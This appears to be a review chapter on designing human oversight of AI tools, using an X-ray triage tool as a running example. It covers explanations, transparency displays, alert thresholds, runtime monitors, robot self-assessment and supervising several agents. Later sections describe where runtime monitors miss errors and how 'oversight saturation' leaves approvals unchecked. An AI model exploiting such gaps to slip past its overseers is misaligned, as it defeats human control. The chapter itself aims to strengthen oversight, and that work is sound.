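People who understand an explanation well can still read too much into it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for a medical prediction and asked about facts that each explanation contained and related facts that it did not. People best understood a map of how the prediction changed with two test results (85% correct), followed by a chart of which results mattered most (68%). Most people also drew conclusions that these two displays do not support. They most often recognised the limits of an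 explanation of what would have to change to reverse the prediction, but only 39% did so. People who over-interpreted an explanation tended to be more confident than those who saw its limits.

The paper's data only partly support its conclusion that the easiest explanations are the most misleading. A diagram of the model's structure was the hardest of the four explanations to understand, but people did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the two easy displays. So making an explanation harder to understand does not by itself help people recognise its limits.

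*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) turned the problem into a test that others can copy. Its 316 participants saw an AI's scores for credit card customers who wanted a higher limit. Each participant was given either a bar chart of how much each fact about the customer had raised or lowered the score, or a set of curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed. They then answered ten questions. "Cannot tell from this explanation" was always an option, and it was the right answer to six of the questions.

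Before the test, some participants had only the explanation and a short note. Others could ask a chatbot about the explanation. One version of the chatbot pointed out when a question went beyond what the explanation covered, and why. The other version also gave a second explanation that answered the question. Nobody had the chatbot during the test.

| Recognised that the explanation could not answer | Bar chart | Curves |
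|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gives a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the fuller version of the chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer (80% against 68% for the bar chart), so they had learned something about the explanations, not just to answer "cannot tell" more often. They took the test straight after the conversation, so how much they would remember a month later is unknown.

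Just adding more explanations did not have this effect. In earlier interviews with nine people, the same researchers put three explanations on one screen, which together contained the answer to every question. Participants tended to stick with their favourite, and some thought the other two confirmed an unjustified conclusion. The easiest remedy for the X-ray tool is a caption: "This patch shows what most affected the flag. It does not mean the rest of the image is normal." The results for the chatbot that only pointed out limits suggest that a caption would help some readers but leave many mistaken.

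### Choosing when to explain

A designer can give no explanation, show one on request, or ask for the person's own answer first. There is little evidence on each option, and much of it comes from crowd workers, but it favours some options over others.

Leaving out the explanation is a better default than it sounds. It suits cases where people can check the output directly in a few seconds, as with the small mazes, or where the explanation would look equally convincing whether the tool is right or wrong. Shymanski and colleagues add cases where people already trust the system enough, such as passengers whose self-driving car takes the same detour every day. That example needs some care, because people who have stopped looking are also the ones who miss the car's errors. One of the sonographers said proof of the model's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. For flags that radiologists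 can check easily, a record of how often flags are right on local images may do more good than a patch explaining each flag.

Where an explanation might help, evidence that people can check is probably better than a reason they have to take on trust. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For the X-ray tool, the closest thing to a source is the same patient's previous X-ray, shown beside the new one. It comes from outside the tool, and radiologists are good at comparing two images.

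Showing explanations on request suits work where cases vary a lot in difficulty, and the analysts in Rajhans's study liked being able to ask for more. It also suits people who find explanations distracting, as some of the clinicians did. But someone who wrongly believes a flag has no reason to ask for its explanation. The system could open the explanation automatically when a flag has a low confidence score or contradicts what the radiologist has already written.

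*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, separates methods that get people to weigh the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the system. Requiring people to give their own answer before they see the AI's does the former. It makes most sense when a system passes a case to a person because it is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. On these questions, people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An organisation that wants a second opinion should therefore ask for the person's answer before showing them the AI's.

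According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the techniques that Buçinca and colleagues used to make people think also led them to reject more correct advice, and people did best with the displays they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose displays by satisfaction survey would drop the ones that worked best. The techniques also take time that staff do not have in an emergency.

The X-ray tool presents a further difficulty because it moves urgent images to the front of the queue. Even if the screen hides the flag until the radiologist has written a first reading, an image at the top has almost certainly been flagged. The hospital could mix a few unflagged images in near the top so that position no longer gives the flag away. Some flagged patients would then wait a few minutes longer, but radiologists would read some unflagged images, which they are most likely to skim, while they still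 expect to find something.

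## Showing live status and raising alerts

An explanation helps a radiologist judge one flag. A shift supervisor has to judge the X-ray tool as a whole while it is running, and for that they need to know:

1. whether the tool is within its operating conditions, meaning the range of situations for which somebody tested and approved it
2. what it is doing now and what it will do next
3. what has changed since the test, such as a new scanner or a new version of the software
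4. what they can still do, and how long they have to do it.

People most need to know their remaining options when a system hands control back to them. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, examined research on ships that operators supervise from shore and found that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on making robots dependable, lists what a handover should include: the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limits, the available actions and the time left. For the X-ray tool, the message might read: "Paused at 14:05. Images from scanner 4 are too dark for the tool. 23 images are waiting in order of arrival. You can restart without scanner 4 or leave the tool off. The next urgent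 referral is due in 40 minutes."

### Current action, reasons and expected outcome

Designers call a display transparent if it shows how the system works. A widely used model by Chen and colleagues has three levels, and each level includes the ones below it. For an unmanned vehicle they might look like this:

- Level 1, current action and goal: "Vehicle 2 is driving to the search area."
- Level 2, reasons: "It is taking the coast road because this mission puts fuel before speed."
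- Level 3, expected outcome: "It should arrive in 14 minutes, or 20 if fog comes in."

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, with advice from an automated system that was right 75% of the time. The basic display showed how the system had weighted fuel, time and the risk of discovery. The more detailed display also showed the conditions the system had considered and their expected effect on both plans.

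| | Plain display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The fuller display would add about four correct decisions per 100 missions, nearly all because people would accept good advice more often. It did not make them noticeably better at catching errors, which is the main reason to have a supervisor.

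Reviews of this research broadly favour transparency, with some disagreement. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found promising results where people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it and could step in. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. However, 12 of the 17 used students or other people without the relevant expertise. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed and more dependence on the automation. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

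The evidence closest to a supervisor's job comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). When the displays showed what the automation was doing to each component, operators responded to faults faster and reported less workload. In a later experiment, a single automated agent started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with these displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information. They may have been watching the agent instead of the plant. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing the tool's activity beside the reading queue on the same screen.

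Giving operators more information does not always help. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that it raised accuracy only among people who scored higher on a measure of attention. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found that it improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting operators choose the level of detail worked no better than fixing it. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system told people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display, but accuracy did not improve. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) recommends showing less to people who know the task well, since they can often infer a system's intentions from its actions.

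Transparency also does not always raise trust. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted reliable advice far more than unreliable advice (Cohen's d above 1), but the amount of detail on the display had no detectable effect on trust.

### Where to set an alert

The X-ray tool can't read some images, perhaps because the patient moved. If nothing catches such an image, the tool processes it anyway and may put a patient with urgent disease at the back of the queue. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 images are unreadable and the hospital can choose between two settings for the monitor that looks for them.

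| Per 10,000 images | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable images caught | 48 | 40 |
| Unreadable images missed | 2 | 10 |
| False alerts | 398 | 40 |
| All alerts | 446 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 11% | 50% |
| Alerts a day, at 300 images a day | 13 | 2 to 3 |

The loose setting raises a false alert on only 4% of readable images, but unreadable images are so rare that it raises eight false alerts for every true one. It catches eight more unreadable images than the strict setting but raises 366 more alerts. If each alert takes two minutes to check, staff spend about an hour and a half for each extra image caught.

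A hospital might accept the loose setting's extra false alerts, since one of the extra unreadable images it catches could show a collapsed lung. But the calculation assumes staff check every alert. If they check all the alerts at the strict setting, they must check at least 83% of those at the loose setting (40 divided by 48) to catch as many unreadable images. With thirteen alerts a day, most of them false, they could easily check fewer than that.

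The right threshold also depends on what an alert makes people do. If it interrupts a radiologist, 398 false alerts are a heavy burden. If the software leaves the image in order of arrival, as it would be without the tool, a false alert does very little harm and the loose setting is the better choice.

### Alarms that people stop answering

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures on alert overload. Security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and report that 83% are false, according to Vectra AI, which sells security products and so benefits if the problem looks large. In hospitals, studies have put the share of invalid alarms between 85% and 99.4%, and an intensive care nurse may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day. Staff then respond more slowly to real emergencies.

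Ignoring such alarms is often reasonable. An analyst who has investigated the same type of alert 200 times and found a harmless cause every time saves time by skipping the next one, but will miss a real problem when one occurs. Telling staff to be more vigilant therefore does not solve the problem.

Alerts that nobody on shift can act on belong in a maintenance log, not in the same list as alerts that need a response. Conklin and colleagues describe a display for a submarine's computer network that shows signs of an intrusion beside a notice about outdated printer firmware. The crew cannot fix some of the faults at sea, and some alerts never clear because they result from how the system was installed.

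One proposal is to adjust alerts to how busy a submarine's crew is. Software would estimate this from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and its recent manoeuvres, and would show fewer low-value alerts when the crew is busy. Because an intrusion may do the most damage at those times, the software would also let more alerts through whenever the submarine's communications exposed it to attack, keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make the crew review a sample. Nobody has yet tested whether the estimate predicts how well people review alerts.

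### Graded alerts

A monitor can use more than one threshold. If every alert at the strict setting would also occur at the loose one, the hospital could split its 446 alerts into two grades:

- "Probably unreadable": 80 alerts, of which 40 are right.
- "Possibly unreadable": 366 alerts, of which 8 are right, or about 1 in 46.

A radiologist could look at the first grade immediately, and someone could review the second in one batch at the end of each shift. This finds as many unreadable images as the loose setting with far fewer interruptions, although some of those images wait a few hours.

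Experiments on graded alerts have had mixed results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite two studies by Wiczorek, Manzey and colleagues in which people did better with graded alarms than with on-off alarms, and two by Bartlett and McCarley in which graded advice made no difference. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that grades help when people have another task to do at the same time and cannot check everything. If so, grades should suit a busy reading room. But people may treat lower-grade alerts as false. In a study of aircraft icing by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

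### Monitors that reject good work

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this trade-off on software that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They built three monitors:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway.
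- The unfamiliar-image monitor checks whether properties such as brightness fall outside the range in the training images.
- The model-behaviour monitor looks for unusual values inside the model after it has processed the image.

The model made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The first three columns below are percentages of all the images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
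|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors but also wrongly rejected nearly a third of all the images. A monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time, so the last column shows that two of the three were barely better than chance at picking out errors in this test. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

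The unfamiliar-image monitor did its intended job much better when the researchers damaged the pictures. With heavy digital noise, the model failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught every failure only because it rejected every image. In moderate fog, it caught about three-quarters of the errors but unnecessarily rejected 59% of all images. The monitor detects unusual conditions rather than model errors.

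A supervisor therefore needs to see which monitor raised an alert. "Outside the approved distance" calls for waiting or taking over, "unfamiliar image" may mean a dirty camera, and "unusual model behaviour" may mean a fault that only the developer can find. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, says that operators may have to diagnose an AI's faults as they emerge. A single red light is unlikely to give them enough information to do this.

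A green status light can also mislead. Dario and colleagues defined the operating conditions by four requirements: a runway with distinctive markings, an aircraft inside the landing zone, a fully visible runway, and clear daylight without bad weather. Their monitor checked only whether the aircraft was inside the landing zone, because the image data had no weather information. In fog, a display reading "Within operating conditions" would have been wrong, but "Position and angle within limits; weather not checked" would have been accurate.

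### Robots that report their own competence

A robot can also estimate how likely it is to succeed and report this before it starts. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested such reports with a simulated robot that had to cross a map containing craters. It computed its report in four steps:

1. The robot simulates the task 100 times. Each run scores 100 for reaching the goal or −100 for falling into a crater, minus 1 for every move.
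2. It weighs the scores above a threshold (zero in this study) against those below it.
3. It converts the balance into an outcome score between −1, when every run falls short, and 1, when every run succeeds.
4. It turns the score into words: "very bad" below −0.75, "bad" up to −0.25, "fair" up to 0.25, "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" from there.

The paper's conversion formula can produce only half that range. The formula (*U* − *L*) / (*U* + *L*) covers all of it, where *U* is the total of the scores above zero and *L* is the absolute value of the total of the scores below zero. Suppose 90 runs reach the goal in 30 moves, scoring 70 each, and 10 end in a crater after 20 moves, scoring −120 each. Then *U* is 6,300, *L* is 1,200 and the score is 0.68, which the robot reports as "good". An operator whose robot is irreplaceable would probably rather read "1 in 10 simulated runs ended in a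 crater".

The study's 155 online participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive, and could switch at any time. Everyone did some tasks without a report. On the other tasks, half the participants saw reports computed as described above, and the rest saw words picked at random.

People who saw computed reports lost fewer robots than people who saw none, but they abandoned more missions. They drove more themselves after a report of "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot after better reports. They tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so inaccurate reports would have misled them. Although computed reports affected who drove, they did not significantly raise trust ratings. Those ratings were much higher for a robot that drove well than for one that drove badly (Cohen's d of about 1).

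The study could have compared computed reports with random ones, but its tests of mission outcomes and trust compared them only with no report, so they do not show that accurate reports worked better than random ones. Any report might have prompted people to pay more attention.

A report made before the task also goes out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a robot predicts what it will see at each step and reassesses itself when its observations are too surprising. It adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one it saw, and if the total is below 5%, it simulates the rest of the task again and issues a new report. Suppose it expected no craters in view with 90% probability, one with 7%, two with 2% and three with 1%. If it sees two, only three craters would have been less likely, so the total is 1%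 and the robot issues a new report.

In simulations where obstacles moved during the task, a robot that reassessed itself along the way made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed itself only at the start. When the obstacles stayed still, the two robots did equally well. No people took part, so it is unknown whether operators would keep up with changing reports. The test was also a best case, because the robot's simulator matched its world except for the obstacles the robot did not know about.

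An outcome score depends on the accuracy of the simulator behind it. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, therefore want a robot to assess five things: its expected outcome, the quality of its planning method, the validity of its model and data, how well it has understood what the user wants, and its past record. They worked out how to compute only the first two. Until robots can also check their own models, a rating of "very good" assumes that the robot's map is correct.

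### What each monitored condition needs

A monitor helps only if somebody has decided in advance what happens when it detects a problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists five things to specify for each condition. The table applies them to the X-ray tool, using invented numbers.

| Assumption | Signal and how often | Threshold | Response and deadline | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
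| Images come from tested scanners | Scanner name, every image | Any scanner not on the list | Leave image in order of arrival, immediately | Shift supervisor |
| The tool flags its usual share of images (18%) | Share flagged, once a day | Below 11% or above 25% | Check 50 images by hand, within a day | Lead radiologist |
| The software is the approved version | Version number, at every start | Any difference | Switch the tool off, before the next image | Hospital manager |
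| The monitor is running | Test signal, every minute | Five minutes without one | Read images in order of arrival, within 15 minutes | Shift supervisor |

The limits for the flagged share are based on how much it varies by chance. With 300 images a day, the share would fall outside 11% to 25% by chance only about once every two years, so a breach is worth investigating. A slow decline could stay inside these limits for months, so the supervisor should also see the trend.

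The deadline is the easiest item to forget, and it depends on how quickly harm could follow. It also limits who can respond. People react too slowly to prevent most collisions, so a robot needs automatic protection. The survey recommends reserving people for ambiguous cases and decisions that leave time to think. The safe response also varies by system. The hospital can switch off the X-ray tool and go back to reading scans in order of arrival, but a robot that is holding up a patient cannot simply stop.

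### Whether the monitor itself is working

A panel with no alerts may mean that there are no problems or that the monitor has crashed. Monitors can also fail partially, by using old data, applying the wrong threshold or covering only some of the conditions. A panel should therefore always show a status, such as "No problem found. Last check 14:32. Patient position not checked." If the monitor stops, the panel should change to "Not monitoring since 13:50" on its own, because a crashed monitor cannot send that message.

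The number of alerts is also evidence of whether the monitor is working. At the strict setting, the X-ray monitor should raise an average of 2.4 alerts a day. If it is working, about one day in 11 will have no alerts, but three such days in a row will happen only about once in 1,300 three-day periods. After three days without an alert, the supervisor should suspect a fault in the monitor. A quicker check is to send it a known unreadable image every morning and see whether the alert appears.

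### Notices of a new version

A change can invalidate a test result without causing any visible failure. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software updates, replaced or recalibrated sensors, new users and new tasks among the changes that should prompt a review. It also advises against releasing an update merely because its average score is better. The update may do worse on the cases that matter most, and staff learned when to doubt the tool by using the old version.

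A useful notice would include what changed, what nobody has retested and what the reader should do differently. A notice for the X-ray tool could read, "Version 3.2 replaced 3.1 on Monday. It found 93 of 100 diseased images in the vendor's test, compared with 90 for 3.1. Nobody has tested it on this hospital's images. The alert settings are still those for 3.1. This week, please report any result that surprises you."

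*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes replacing occasional audits with a continuous signal. Automated checks would each pass or fail, and software would combine the results into a status for each claim, system and organisation. This would suit systems that change weekly, and it addresses the problem of certificates that stay in force after the tested version has been replaced. But a single combined status, like an overall grade, hides the individual checks. A supervisor needs to get quickly from a "failed" status to the check that failed, and to know which checks are behind a "passed" status.

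### One person supervising several agents

The problems grow when one person supervises several AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little help. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), even a person with one agent has to pursue their own goal, authorize the agent's actions, check its accuracy, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee their consequences, all at once.

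People can check an AI system's work carefully and still miss faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, which are faults that produce no error message. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. They caught far more defects on some tasks than on others but were about equally confident on all of them. A supervisor's confidence and the number of checks they run are therefore unreliable measures of oversight. A display could help by showing gaps in the evidence, for example "All 40 tests passed. No test covers refunds."

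More experienced people may do better, but there is little evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports on 17 software developers who use agents at work, 12 of them at the same company. The developers gave their agents fairly small jobs, so they could skip live monitoring and review the result afterwards. Relying on later review becomes harder when a job runs for days or when an agent's actions, such as sending emails, take effect immediately.

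*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review. Repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. This can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

Suppose one person supervises ten agents and each asks for approval 12 times an hour. A proper check takes two minutes, so the supervisor can check only 30 of the 120 requests made each hour. If all 120 get approved, the log will show complete human oversight, although nobody properly checked at least 90 of them. The status panel should include the supervisor's workload, for example "120 requests this hour, 30 opened, typical time 4 seconds", and the supervisor's manager should see it too. These figures can reveal that nobody is checking, but good figures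 do not prove that the checks would catch a fault. To test that, the organisation would have to plant errors, as in a reliance drill.

The supervisor could also check only some of the requests. Conklin and colleagues suggest four levels of review: let the software handle the item and log it, check only its riskiest step, check all of it, or send it to outside experts. Suppose 15 of the 120 requests would do things that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or paying money. Checking all 15 takes half an hour, which leaves time to check a random 15 of the other 105. If one agent made the same mistake ten times among the other 105, the supervisor would have about an 80% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance of seeing a mistake made only once would be 1 in 7, so the supervisor should always check any action that could do serious harm in a single attempt.
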